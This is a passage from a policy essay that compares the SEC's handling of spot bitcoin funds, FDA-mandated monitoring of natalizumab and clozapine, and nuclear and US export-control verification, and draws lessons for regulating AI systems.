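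Grayscale argued that the same reasoning applied to its own fund, and on 29 August 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington agreed. Judge Rao wrote that an agency must treat like cases alike or explain why it does not. Grayscale had presented evidence that spot and CME futures prices were 99.9 percent correlated, which the SEC did not contest. The surveillance agreements were identical. If the CME could detect spot-market manipulation that affected a futures fund, the SEC needed to explain why the CME could not do so for a spot fund.

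The SEC had argued that correlation did not prove that manipulation of spot bitcoin would affect futures in a similar way. Rao accepted that correlation does not generally prove causation, but noted that futures derive their prices from the spot market, which made the correlation strong evidence of a causal link. The SEC had also called the question of which market moved first "central" for Grayscale and "unnecessary" for the futures funds, without giving a good reason for the difference.

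The court was also not persuaded that the fund might dominate futures prices. Grayscale owned no futures, so it could influence the CME only through the spot market, where it held 3.4 percent of all bitcoin. The SEC had approved the futures funds partly because the CME's bitcoin market had grown large and mature, and Rao saw no reason why that shouldn't help Grayscale too.

The SEC's distinction had some substance. A futures fund's assets are the CME contracts themselves, so any distortion in their price appears on the CME. A spot fund could suffer from a distortion that never reaches the CME, but the SEC had offered no evidence that this was likely. After the court ruled, the SEC found a weakness in the 99.9 percent figure, which apparently came from daily price levels over only four months. Two prices that both drift over time can look closely related when they are not.

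The ruling for Grayscale set aside the SEC's refusal but did not order it to approve the fund. Grayscale had also argued that the significant-market test was unlawful because it turned one way of preventing fraud into a separate legal requirement. The court expressly left that question undecided, so Jones Day's *Grayscale Scores Win Against the SEC* (2023) described the test as untouched. The burden of proof remained with the exchange, and the SEC could have refused again on other grounds, as Hunton's *SEC Approves 11 Bitcoin Spot ETFs* pointed out.

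### The approvals and the evidence behind them

On 10 January 2024 the SEC approved Grayscale's fund and ten others. In its *Order Granting Accelerated Approval of Proposed Rule Changes* (2024), the agency still did not accept that the CME was a market of significant size related to spot bitcoin, but it approved the funds because the exchanges had shown "other means" of preventing fraud and manipulation.

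Those other means were largely the same surveillance agreements with the CME, but there was new evidence that the CME's surveillance would pick up manipulation in the spot market. One application, for a fund from ARK and 21Shares, included an analysis of how closely spot and futures prices moved together over two years. The SEC checked it with its own study, comparing CME futures with bitcoin prices on Coinbase and Kraken from March 2021 to October 2023. It measured changes in price instead of price levels, and repeated the calculation for each three-month period to see whether the relationship held.

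| Interval between prices | Lowest correlation over the whole period | Range across three-month periods |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 98.4% | 95.0–99.2% |
| Five minutes | 94.2% | 84.0–94.5% |
| One minute | 76.9% | 67.9–83.2% |

The SEC concluded from these results that manipulation affecting spot prices would probably affect CME futures prices in a similar way, so the CME's surveillance could help detect it. It acknowledged that correlation doesn't show causation or which market moves first. It had therefore stopped requiring the proof that Grayscale had failed to provide in 2022. The evidence is also weaker for brief manipulation, because the two markets moved together much less closely from minute to minute.

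Hunton's lawyers thought the SEC had "conceded defeat", while the SEC itself credited better evidence. Both accounts are partly right. The SEC's new study was much more careful than the earlier figures, but it used data that anyone could obtain, some of it by subscription. More than a year of that data already existed when the SEC refused Grayscale, so the agency could have done a shorter version of the study then, although its rules left that work to the applicant.

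The SEC did not rely on direct surveillance of the spot market when it approved the funds. Two of the exchanges had planned agreements with Coinbase to obtain data on its bitcoin trades, but they dropped the agreements from their final applications. Critics had objected that Coinbase handled only a small share of global trading and was not registered with either federal market regulator. The SEC said the planned agreements were not a basis for its decision.

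Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, stressed that the approval covered only bitcoin funds and did not endorse bitcoin, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Approves Exchange Listings for Spot Bitcoin ETPs* (2024). The National Law Review's *2024* (2024) says that funds holding other cryptocurrencies might have to pass a similar correlation test, and that some might fail.

In September 2025 the SEC approved general listing standards for commodity funds, including crypto funds. An exchange can now list a fund that meets them without a separate SEC decision. A commodity qualifies if it trades on a market that belongs to the Intermarket Surveillance Group, or if futures on it have traded for at least six months on a regulated market with which the exchange has a surveillance-sharing agreement. It also qualifies if an exchange already lists a fund with at least 40 percent of its assets exposed to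 the commodity. The SEC kept surveillance as a basis for listing but replaced the argument over whether a market was of significant size with conditions that an applicant can check in advance.

### Burden, attainability and equal treatment

The SEC's test was formally the presumptive version of the principle, because an exchange without the required surveillance could still win approval by other means, but in practice it was close to the strict version. An exchange that proved bitcoin was as hard to manipulate as gold would still have failed, because gold funds had surveillance agreements too. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by inviting developers to show that an unmonitored system is safe, then rejecting any evidence that developers of monitored systems could also offer.

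A burden of proof is also fairer when the applicant can obtain the proof. NYSE Arca could study public prices, but it could not inspect customer accounts on overseas platforms or make those platforms accept regulation. A company that builds a product on another firm's AI model may be in a similar position if the regulator asks for records that only the model's developer holds. A developer that runs its own model has much less excuse for failing to provide such records.

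Grayscale complained that nobody could satisfy the SEC's significant-market test. The SEC replied that two futures funds had done so, and that it had told spot applicants what to prove. But the futures funds held assets that traded on the market under surveillance, which a spot fund by definition did not. No spot bitcoin fund passed the test, and the SEC approved such funds in 2024 on other grounds. A regulator may have good reason to set a condition that no current product can meet, but it should then admit that it is imposing a ban and say what would end the ban.

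The court's demand for equal treatment would matter just as much for AI. Suppose a regulator refuses one company's AI agent because its logs would not reveal misuse spread across many accounts, but approves a rival agent with the same logs. The regulator might have a good reason, such as that the rival cannot send money, but under the reasoning in Grayscale's case it would have to give that reason and support it with evidence. Uyeda, an SEC commissioner, pointed out the same inconsistency in a statement on the bitcoin approvals. Because each approval limits what a regulator can later refuse, the regulator has reason to define adequate monitoring before the first application arrives.

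### What the delay cost and what it prevented

The SEC approved the funds a little over ten years after the first application, according to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *SEC Approves Spot Bitcoin Exchange-Traded Products* (2024). Grayscale told the SEC in 2022 that listing its trust would unlock about $8 billion for investors, because the shares were trading well below the value of the bitcoin behind them. By the time of the court's ruling, Grayscale's estimate was over $4 billion, and the discount had been as large as 30 percent.

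These figures come from the company that wanted approval, and they overstate the loss to investors as a group. Someone who sold at a discount lost money, but the buyer would gain it if the discount closed. However, the estimates leave out the premium that many earlier buyers paid. Between May 2015 and the end of 2021, the shares often traded above the value of their bitcoin. When they did, the premium averaged 37 percent, and it peaked at 142 percent. A listed fund would probably have spared many buyers that premium.

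Investors who turned to futures funds faced a different expense, because futures expire and a fund has to keep replacing its contracts, often at a higher price. Grayscale cited an October 2021 analysis that found these replacements would have cost a bitcoin futures fund 28 percent of its value over the previous year. The cost in other years would vary with the gap between futures prices. Other critics said the refusals pushed people into holding bitcoin themselves, with the risk of theft or lost access.

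The SEC described the dangers but did not base its refusals on an estimate of the losses that refusing would prevent. It listed wash trading (traders faking activity by dealing with themselves), price manipulation by large holders, hacking, trading on inside or false information, and fraud at the platforms. A surveillance-sharing agreement would help investigators identify those responsible and might deter others.

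The refusals could prevent only some of this harm. Investors could still buy bitcoin itself and Grayscale's shares, which traded outside the exchanges, and from 2021 they could buy futures funds whose prices also depended on the spot market. The refusals most clearly protected people who would have bought a listed spot fund and nothing else. Spot bitcoin funds were already trading in other countries during these years, so a study of manipulation in those funds could help show how much the refusals protected American investors.

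## Medicines sold only with monitoring

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a dangerous drug for sale on condition that doctors monitor every patient who takes it, though it has no rule like those that kept out banks and bitcoin funds for lack of supervision. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, returned to the market on this condition in 2006, after two patients had died of a brain infection. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, came with compulsory blood tests from 1989. The FDA stopped requiring reports of those tests in 2025.

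### Grounds for refusing a drug

The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section sets out when the FDA must refuse a drug. Three of the grounds concern safety:

- The maker did not run adequate tests, by every reasonably applicable method, to show whether the drug is safe.
- The tests show that the drug is unsafe, or fail to show that it is safe.
- The FDA has too little information to determine whether the drug is safe.

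The other grounds concern effectiveness, manufacturing, labelling and patents. The Code of Federal Regulations section *Refusal to approve an NDA* (new drug application) expands the list to twenty grounds, including a maker's refusal to let inspectors see its facilities and records. Neither list includes a ground for refusing a drug because nobody could monitor it.

The omission matters less than it might because, whether or not a drug can be monitored, its maker must show that it is safe. The FDA also judges safety under the conditions of use on the proposed label, which can include blood tests or scans. The FDA could presumably still refuse a drug that was safe only with tests no clinic could carry out, but the formal ground would be that the maker had not shown it to be safe.

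Supervision is more explicit before and after approval. While a drug is experimental, the FDA may require the doctors running a trial to sign an agreement that they, or investigators answerable to them, will personally supervise the patients. Once a drug is on sale, the FDA may withdraw its approval, without showing that the drug has hurt anyone, if the maker never set up a system for keeping the required records or repeatedly or deliberately failed to make required reports.

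### From restricted distribution to REMS

A 1992 rule let the FDA approve effective drugs that people could use safely only under restrictions. The FDA could limit such a drug to certain facilities or specially trained doctors, or make its supply depend on specified medical procedures. The restrictions had to be proportionate to the danger. The FDA could withdraw the drug if the restrictions proved inadequate or the maker did not follow them.

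Congress wrote a broader version of this power into law in 2007. The FDA can now require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), a safety plan that the drug's maker must carry out. Some plans involve little more than leaflets for patients or letters to doctors. The strictest contain "elements to assure safe use". The U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* section lets the FDA impose these on an effective drug that "can be approved only if, or would be withdrawn unless, such elements are required". The elements may include special training for prescribers, certification of pharmacies, proof of a laboratory test before each supply, monitoring of every patient, and a registry of everyone who takes the drug.

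This is close to the conditional version of the principle, though the law phrases it as a permission. The power is narrower than an AI regulator might want, because the restrictions must address a specific serious risk already listed on the drug's label. A regulator with the same power over AI could require monitoring for a known danger, such as help with building weapons, but not merely because a general-purpose system might fail in an unforeseen way.

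The law also says the restrictions must not unduly obstruct patients' access to the drug, particularly for people with life-threatening diseases or those who live far from medical care. The restrictions must fit existing drug distribution systems as far as practicable. The drug's maker must assess the plan after 18 months, after three years and in the seventh year, and the FDA can add, change or remove requirements at any time.

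### How natalizumab came back

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, is an antibody that stops immune cells from moving from the blood into inflamed tissue. Patients receive it by infusion every four weeks. *Uncertainty in Benefit and Risk* (Temple, 2014), a presentation by a senior FDA official, reports that the drug reduced the yearly rate of multiple sclerosis relapses by about 68 percent compared with a placebo. Because few other treatments existed, the FDA approved it in November 2004 on one year of data and required the maker, Biogen Idec, to supply a second year.

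The main trials had involved about 4,000 patients, but only about 1,100 people with multiple sclerosis had taken natalizumab for a year or more, according to Jones and Katz in *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*. None had developed PML, a brain infection that usually kills or severely disables. Most people carry the virus that causes PML, and the virus does damage when the immune system is weak.

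Biogen Idec withdrew natalizumab in February 2005 after three trial patients developed PML, according to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*. Two had multiple sclerosis and had taken natalizumab with interferon, another treatment, for more than two years. The third had Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, and had received eight doses. About 7,000 people had received at least one dose by then. Doctors found these cases by following trial patients for longer. The FDA could not have demanded monitoring for PML in 2004 because nobody knew then that the drug caused it.

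When natalizumab returned on 5 June 2006 with compulsory monitoring, the evidence and the conditions of use had also changed. Biogen Idec had re-examined its trial patients, including 1,869 with multiple sclerosis who had taken the drug for an average of 120 weeks, and found no more cases of PML. That put the risk at about 3 in 3,000. The second year of data had confirmed the benefit. The FDA also restricted natalizumab to patients taking no other drugs that act on the immune system, and generally to those who had not responded to another treatment or could not tolerate it. The label now carried a prominent warning about PML. In March 2006 an advisory committee had voted unanimously to bring the drug back, after hearing from patients who knew it could kill them and still wanted it.

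No one can say how much each change contributed to the decision, but only monitoring addressed the possibility that the risk would rise with longer use. Temple called the rate of PML a major uncertainty because few people had taken natalizumab for more than two years.

The monitoring programme, TOUCH, covers every patient in the United States. Prescribers, pharmacies and infusion centres must register, and each patient must enrol. Patients have a brain scan before they start, so that doctors can later tell PML from multiple sclerosis. Doctors re-examine them at three months, at six months and every six months after that. Before every infusion, staff go through a checklist with the patient. If any answer suggests a problem, they must call the prescriber and get specific permission before giving the infusion. If the centre doesn't return the checklist, Biogen Idec, with some allowances, sends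 no more of the drug for that patient.

TOUCH both monitors patients for harm and controls the drug's supply, and missing information is enough to stop that supply. It could do less for patients who developed PML, because the disease had no known treatment. Doctors could stop the infusions and use plasma exchange to clear natalizumab from the blood faster, but most patients treated this way then had an inflammatory reaction as their immune systems recovered.

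### What doctors learned about the risk

The FDA's *Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri) Information* (August 2008) reported two new cases in patients taking natalizumab alone. In 2006 all the known cases in multiple sclerosis patients had also involved interferon, so it was reasonable to hope that natalizumab alone would be safer. By August 2008 about 39,000 people worldwide had used the drug, some 12,000 of them for at least a year. Both new cases were in Europe. The American programme had found none among about 7,500 patients treated for more than a year.

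The number of cases kept rising as more people took natalizumab for longer, and Temple counted 401 by September 2013. By then, however, doctors could estimate a patient's risk from three facts: how long the patient had taken the drug, whether the patient had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system, and whether the patient's blood contained antibodies to the virus. Temple gave these rates for patients with the antibodies:

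| Time on natalizumab | No earlier immunosuppressants | Earlier immunosuppressants |
|---|---|---|
| 1–24 months | under 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 25–48 months | 3 in 1,000 | 13 in 1,000 |
| 49–72 months | 7 in 1,000 | 9 in 1,000 |

The worry about longer use had been justified, and for some patients the risk was many times the 2006 estimate. The FDA still kept natalizumab on sale. Doctors could now warn a patient whose risk was about to rise, and that patient could switch to a newer drug.

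Jones and Katz, who worked in the FDA's neurology division, said nearly complete follow-up had revealed that risk depended on the length of treatment and on earlier use of immunosuppressants. They were less sure that TOUCH protected the patients enrolled in it, and ended their presentation by asking, "Does it really help?" Every American patient had to enrol, so there was no similar group outside the programme for comparison. There is good evidence that TOUCH produced knowledge, but much weaker evidence that it prevented deaths.

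### Clozapine and compulsory blood tests

Clozapine is the only drug the FDA has approved for schizophrenia that resists other treatment. In the trial that supported its approval, 30 percent of patients on clozapine improved substantially within six weeks, compared with 4 percent on another antipsychotic. These figures come from the FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024), a briefing for its outside advisers. Clozapine also reduces suicidal behaviour.

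Clozapine's best-known danger is severe neutropenia, an extreme shortage of neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight infection. Doctors diagnose it when a patient has fewer than 500 neutrophils per microlitre of blood. Soon after clozapine went on sale in Finland, 18 of 2,000 patients developed the condition and 8 died, according to *Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing*. The FDA approved the drug in 1989 on condition that every patient had a weekly blood test, and pharmacies could not supply it without the test.

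The scheme seemed to save lives. Of 112 cases of severe neutropenia reported worldwide by the end of 1986, 35 percent were fatal. By August 1997, under weekly testing, about 3 percent of 585 cases were fatal. The FDA concluded that testing had clearly reduced deaths. A doctor who notices a falling count can stop the drug before an infection takes hold. But the comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because routine testing finds mild cases that would otherwise go unreported, and doctors have also become better at treating the condition.

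Testing also showed when patients were most at risk. In 1997 the manufacturer, Novartis, analysed the records of 96,821 American patients. It found 8.6 cases of severe neutropenia per 1,000 person-years in the first six months of treatment, 0.7 from then to the end of the second year, and 0.2 after three and a half years. (A thousand person-years could be 1,000 people followed for a year, or 2,000 for six months.) Novartis calculated that if testing stopped after six months, the rate would be 3.6, similar to that of a drug already on sale without compulsory tests.

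An advisory committee recommended making clozapine blood tests optional after the first year, but the FDA only made them less frequent. In 1998 it reduced them to one every two weeks after six months, and in 2005 to one every four weeks after the first year. In 2015 it lowered the blood counts at which doctors had to interrupt treatment. It also set separate limits for people whose counts are naturally low, a harmless trait common among people of African descent that had kept many of them off the drug.

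### A scheme the FDA could not enforce

By 2008, clozapine's manufacturers were running six monitoring programmes, and doctors, pharmacies and patients had to enrol in the one for each product they used. The FDA replaced them in 2015 with a single REMS. The manufacturers had to transfer 50,000 prescribers, 28,000 pharmacies and 90,000 patient records, and faults in the new system interrupted some patients' treatment. This put those patients at risk, because stopping clozapine suddenly can bring psychosis back quickly.

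In August 2016 the manufacturers estimated that 52 percent of patients would not be able to get clozapine if pharmacies had to find a current blood count in the system before dispensing it. Many of those patients may have had the test, but their doctors hadn't entered the result. The FDA never enforced that requirement. After a second troubled relaunch in November 2021, it stopped enforcing the other main requirements.

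It is hard to say how many people full enforcement would have harmed. In its briefing, the FDA first estimated that more than 45,000 people a year might have had their treatment delayed or withheld. In a correction, the FDA (2024) dropped that figure and said that 64,208 patients had obtained clozapine through exceptions to the normal checks. Some of them would presumably have got the drug anyway after a telephone call or a late form.

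The clozapine registry's data were also poor. After the 2021 relaunch, some users entered blood counts in the wrong unit, so a healthy count of 8,000 appeared as 8. The number of patients with apparent severe neutropenia jumped from fewer than 250 in each earlier reporting period to 5,467 in the next, and doctors could no longer rely on the registry to identify who was ill. The registry was also supposed to record what happened to patients harmed by neutropenia, but only seven of roughly 700 reports of such harm over two periods included any outcome. By contrast, doctors had learned from natalizumab's much smaller programme which patients were most at risk.

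### The studies behind the decision

The FDA began a full review in 2023 to find out whether the danger had changed and whether doctors understood it and were testing their patients.

The most reliable evidence on the danger came from the Department of Veterans Affairs, which had actual test results from its own hospitals and clinics. Its researchers followed 6,488 patients who started clozapine between 1999 and 2023. About 0.4 percent developed severe neutropenia within a year, compared with the FDA's 1989 estimate of 1.3 percent. Neutropenia probably caused two deaths. The FDA suspected that the rate was low partly because the department tested patients closely and its doctors often stopped clozapine at the first mild fall in the neutrophil count. The study therefore shows that the risk is small with good monitoring, but it is weak evidence about the risk without it.

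Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston used insurance claims to compare 16,873 people starting clozapine with the same number of similar people starting olanzapine, another antipsychotic. In the first six months, hospitals admitted clozapine patients with a diagnosis of neutropenia at a rate of 5.9 per 1,000 person-years, about twice the rate for olanzapine. For admissions with neutropenia as the main diagnosis, the rate was 2.2, about twelve times that for olanzapine, though these figures come from very few cases. The claims had no test results and would have missed patients who died before reaching hospital.

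The Brigham researchers also looked at 62,003 occasions on which a patient started clozapine. Only 63 percent followed a recent blood test. In the first six months, when patients should have about four tests a month, the median was 2.1. The FDA did a similar study with Sentinel, its system for analysing insurance claims and health records, and divided the results into three periods:

| First six months of treatment | 2010–Sept 2015 | Oct 2015–2019 | 2020–April 2023 |
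|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test in the 30 days before starting | 69% | 65% | 63% |
| No blood test on record after starting | 16% | 20% | 22% |
| Median tests a month, among the rest | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Median for people with no clozapine in the previous six months | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Never more than 10 days between tests | 10% | 9% | 7% |

The figure of 3.1 in the briefing's summary covers only the patients most likely to be new to clozapine. The main group had about half as many tests. Insurance claims miss some tests, particularly those done in hospital, so true testing rates were probably higher in both groups.

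The FDA reasoned that strict enforcement could not be adding much, because very few patients were dying even though doctors were testing less often than they should. The FDA acknowledged a gap in this argument, which is that none of the studies could show how much the REMS contributed to the testing that did take place. Testing also declined over the three periods, as the FDA relaxed its enforcement. That might mean enforcement had mattered, but the last period includes the pandemic, when the FDA let doctors skip tests, and the mix of insurers also changed.

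Doctors were also less hostile to the testing rules than the later vote suggests. Of 196 prescribers who answered a survey, 60 percent said the rules often delayed treatment, but 68 percent thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Only 30 percent of the doctors approached replied, and the survey left out those who had been put off prescribing clozapine altogether.

### The vote and the end of the scheme

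On 19 November 2024 the FDA asked its advisers whether safe use required doctors to record test results in the REMS and pharmacies to verify them. They voted 14 to 1 that it did not, and 14 to 1 that compulsory training was unnecessary. The FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024) record that most members trusted doctors to keep testing, as they do with other dangerous drugs that have no such scheme. Some expected a few patients to miss tests, but accepted this because untreated schizophrenia is also dangerous. Psychiatric News (2024) reported that Sascha Dublin, an epidemiologist on the panel, hoped for ways to support monitoring without a "punitive and technocratic approach".

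The member who voted to keep the reporting of test results suggested a simpler scheme for the first 18 weeks, when the danger is greatest. Evidence on timing supports this. *Clozapine-Associated Neutropenia among People on Clozapine in Japan*, a national study, found only two cases of the most severe form of neutropenia in 11,361 person-years of treatment after the second year. Ending the requirement after 18 weeks would have spared long-term patients most of the burden, but new patients would still have faced delays.

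The FDA ended the scheme completely. It stopped expecting anyone to take part from 24 February 2025, according to its *Information on Clozapine* (2025), and formally removed the REMS on 13 June. In August the FDA (2025) explained that severe neutropenia was still a risk and could be fatal, and that doctors should keep testing on the same schedule. But it considered the label's warnings sufficient, and said the REMS might prevent patients from getting treatment.

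Removing the REMS did not solve the access problem. American pharmacies dispensed clozapine to just under 148,000 outpatients in 2023, while roughly 800,000 to 1.2 million people had schizophrenia that resisted other drugs. Use stayed about level from 2016 to 2023 despite changes in enforcement, which suggests that other obstacles also mattered. Clozapine can also damage the heart and cause seizures and dangerous constipation, and many psychiatrists have little experience with it. *Clozapine Remains Underused After REMS Elimination* (Rubio, 2026) discusses why so few patients were getting the drug more than a year after the REMS ended. One remaining barrier was that insurers' payments did not reflect the extra care clozapine requires.

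### Adding a requirement and taking it away

The monitoring requirement allowed the sale of two drugs that the FDA might otherwise have refused. This is the most favourable case for making supervision a condition of approval, and it depends on having something specific to watch for. A blood count gives a doctor a number to compare with a threshold for action. Natalizumab's checklist is cruder, but doctors still use it to check for the symptoms of one known disease. Many AI systems have no equivalent of the blood count, so a general duty to monitor them might achieve little.

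The histories also suggest treating a new requirement partly as an investigation, with a question to answer and a date for deciding what to do with the answer. With natalizumab, the question was whether risk rose with longer use, and doctors had an answer within a few years. With clozapine, Novartis had documented the decline in risk by 1997, but monthly tests for long-term patients stayed compulsory for decades. The law set a timetable for assessments, and the manufacturers submitted seven reports on the clozapine REMS, but the FDA still spent nine years administering rules it was unwilling to enforce.

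The FDA eventually dropped the REMS requirement because it was a real burden with no proven benefit, even though nobody had shown it was useless. This follows from the statute, which allows such restrictions only where the drug could not otherwise stay on the market. A maker must prove that its drug is safe, and the FDA must be able to justify the restrictions it adds. An AI regulator that adopted both rules would be strict about admitting systems and fairly quick to lift conditions whose value it could not demonstrate.

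The FDA removed the central record of clozapine tests and the pharmacy's power to withhold the drug, but it did not decide that clozapine no longer needed supervision. Tens of thousands of doctors still know what to look for, can order a test and can stop the treatment. If a regulator lifted a monitoring requirement from an AI system whose developer was the only party able to see how people used it, there might be nobody left to notice a failure.

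## Dual-use exports and research that cannot be checked

Dual-use goods and research have both civilian and weapons uses. A reactor that generates electricity also makes plutonium, and an experiment that explains how a virus spreads may help someone make it spread faster. Inspecting the goods doesn't reveal what the buyer will do with them, so governments try to check the buyer. This is harder than monitoring a patient on clozapine, whom the doctor will see again. An exporter may never see a machine again after it crosses a border, and the buyer's government may keep inspectors out.

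Governments respond differently when a check fails. Nuclear suppliers refuse to sell, while American export officials start with extra paperwork and may later require a licence. American funders of pathogen research can withhold the money.

### Nuclear supply and full-scope safeguards

Safeguards are the accounts, seals, cameras and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that a country is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agree on conditions of sale, grew out of an Indian nuclear test in 1974. India had made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful use. The group published its first guidelines in 1978 to help keep exports out of nuclear explosives and unsafeguarded facilities, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *What are the NSG Guidelines?*

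Those guidelines required safeguards on the exported items and what they produced, but not on the buyer's other facilities. A country could therefore run an inspected foreign reactor beside an uninspected weapons programme. Imported fuel could even help the weapons programme by letting the country save its own uranium for bombs. Full-scope safeguards address this problem by covering all of a country's nuclear material. Notes in a British Foreign Office file, *Page 4 from FCO 177-96* (2023), record that Britain, France, Belgium and Switzerland had made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply by about 1991 and that the group needed a common policy. The group adopted one in 1992.

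The condition applies to sales to every country except the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a weapon before 1967. If any other country keeps even one plant closed to inspectors, suppliers should refuse it reactors and fuel, even if its record gives them no reason for suspicion. The guidelines make a narrow exception for items essential to the safety of existing plants. Otherwise they follow the strict version of the principle, though only for nuclear trade. They are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own export rules.

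### The exception for India

India never joined the treaty and would not open its military facilities to inspection, so the requirement for full-scope safeguards excluded it. The United States proposed an exception, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted by consensus on 6 September 2008, according to the group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008). The group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) set aside the paragraphs that imposed this requirement, allowing suppliers to sell to Indian civil facilities that the IAEA inspected.

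In return, India promised to separate its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones, sign an Additional Protocol giving inspectors wider access, and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. It also promised to control its nuclear exports and not to spread the technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, either of which can yield material for bombs.

The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, called the decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions" in its *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008). It rejected the American claim that the exception brought India into the non-proliferation mainstream. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom said the United States had strong-armed six governments that openly opposed the deal. The waiver was vague about what would end it. Rediff's *No direct reference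 to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) pointed out that the text did not directly mention future Indian tests. Each supplier could still decide for itself to stop selling.

There was also a case for the exception. Refusing to trade had not persuaded India to give up its weapons, and it left suppliers with little to offer in exchange for more inspections. Burt (2010), a British Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that Britain had long supported the exception so that India could develop civil nuclear power. Under its separation plan, India would open 14 of its 22 power reactors, so inspectors would see more than before. But India could still save its own uranium for weapons, which full-scope safeguards were meant to prevent.

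In 2011 the group tightened its rules for the most sensitive technology. Suppliers should sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment only to treaty members in full compliance with comprehensive safeguards, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines for the export of sensitive technologies* (2011). India did not qualify, but its foreign minister, S. M. Krishna, told parliament that India expected suppliers to honour the 2008 exception and cooperate fully, as domain-b's *India expects NSG members to abide by 2008 clean waiver* (2011) reported.

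The full-scope condition had been in place for 16 years before a powerful supplier wanted an exception for a large customer. An AI regulator could face the same pressure if it refused a system that an allied government or a major industry wanted. The suppliers at least made the exception openly, attached conditions, and kept refusing where the danger was greatest.

Inspectors have caught some cheating under full-scope safeguards and missed some. In 1992 the IAEA found that samples from North Korea did not match the plutonium the country had declared. In Iraq, inspectors visited declared sites for years without finding a secret enrichment programme, which was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA developed the Additional Protocol largely in response. An AI inspectorate that examined only the systems developers declared could miss undeclared ones in the same way.

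### When American officials cannot verify a buyer

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of thousands of less specialised goods, such as machine tools and lasers. It runs end-use checks to find out whether foreign buyers are legitimate and reliable. Officials can make a pre-licence check before they decide on an application, or a post-shipment verification after the goods arrive.

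The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) gives three sorts of reasons why a check may fail:

- Officials cannot find the buyer at the address on the export documents, or reach it by telephone or email.
- The buyer's government does not respond to requests for a visit, or refuses to schedule one in time.
- The buyer cannot produce the goods or show what happened to them.

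The third is much better evidence of diversion than the second, which may have nothing to do with the buyer. In any of these cases, the bureau may put the buyer on its Unverified List. It uses this list when it cannot confirm that a buyer is legitimate but may not know enough to add the buyer to the more restrictive Entity List.

| | Unverified List | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for listing | Officials could not complete a satisfactory check | Specific facts give reasonable cause to believe that the buyer acts against US interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so |
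| Effect on exporters | They lose the exceptions that let them ship some controlled goods without a licence, and need a statement from the buyer before shipping goods that require no licence | They need a licence for whatever goods the buyer's entry specifies |
| Way off the list | The buyer demonstrates its legitimacy to a senior enforcement official | A committee drawn from several departments agrees unanimously |

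Exporters can still supply a buyer on the Unverified List by applying for licences, and can ship uncontrolled goods once the buyer has given them its statement. Failed verification therefore leads first to closer scrutiny. The Entity List can have the effect of a ban, because officials must often presume that they should refuse a licence to supply a listed buyer. The committee can add a buyer by majority vote but needs unanimity to remove one, so one member's doubt can keep a buyer on the list.

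### The two 60-day limits

A government could block a check by never arranging it, and until October 2022 the bureau had no deadline for responding. That month, a memorandum set two deadlines. If a host government's inaction prevents a check within 60 days of a request, the bureau starts the process of adding the buyer to the Unverified List. If the obstruction lasts another 60 days after the listing, the bureau does the same for the Entity List, according to JD Supra's *New BIS Policy Cracks Down*. For firms already on the Unverified List, the second period began on 7 October, the day of the memorandum, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*.

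The bureau also amended the Entity List rules to match, so that a government's sustained lack of cooperation can now support a listing. It acknowledged in the rules that a buyer may pose a significant risk because of circumstances outside its control. The law firm Paul Hastings objected in *New U.S. Semiconductor Technology Controls Impose Strict Burdens* that officials could now list a company purely for what its government did. Such a company would find it hard to challenge the decision, because the facts behind it might have nothing to do with the company's own behaviour.

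The objection resembles that of a sound bank whose home supervisor is weak. In the bureau's view, a buyer that hasn't been checked creates a risk of diversion, no matter who prevented the check. That risk justifies caution, but it isn't evidence that the buyer is guilty. The two-step policy partly reflects this distinction by giving the buyer's government time to cooperate before its companies face the heavier restrictions.

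There is some evidence that the deadlines worked. In the October rule the bureau added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies and several universities, and removed nine that it had verified. *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High-Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List* reports that the bureau removed another 27 in December 2022 after confirming that they were legitimate. The timing suggests that the threat of the Entity List encouraged China's government to allow checks, though some might have gone ahead anyway.

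These figures count changes to a list, not diversions. The 31 additions do not show that any of those organisations had diverted goods, and the removals show that some buyers on the list were acceptable. Judging how well the checks work would require the bureau to publish how many it made, how many failed for each reason, and how many revealed missing goods. Even then, the results would not show how common diversion was among unvisited buyers, because officials choose which buyers to visit.

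### How AI chips escaped the controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but it has relied heavily on sellers to know their customers. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. Huang maintained that the company had complied with the controls.

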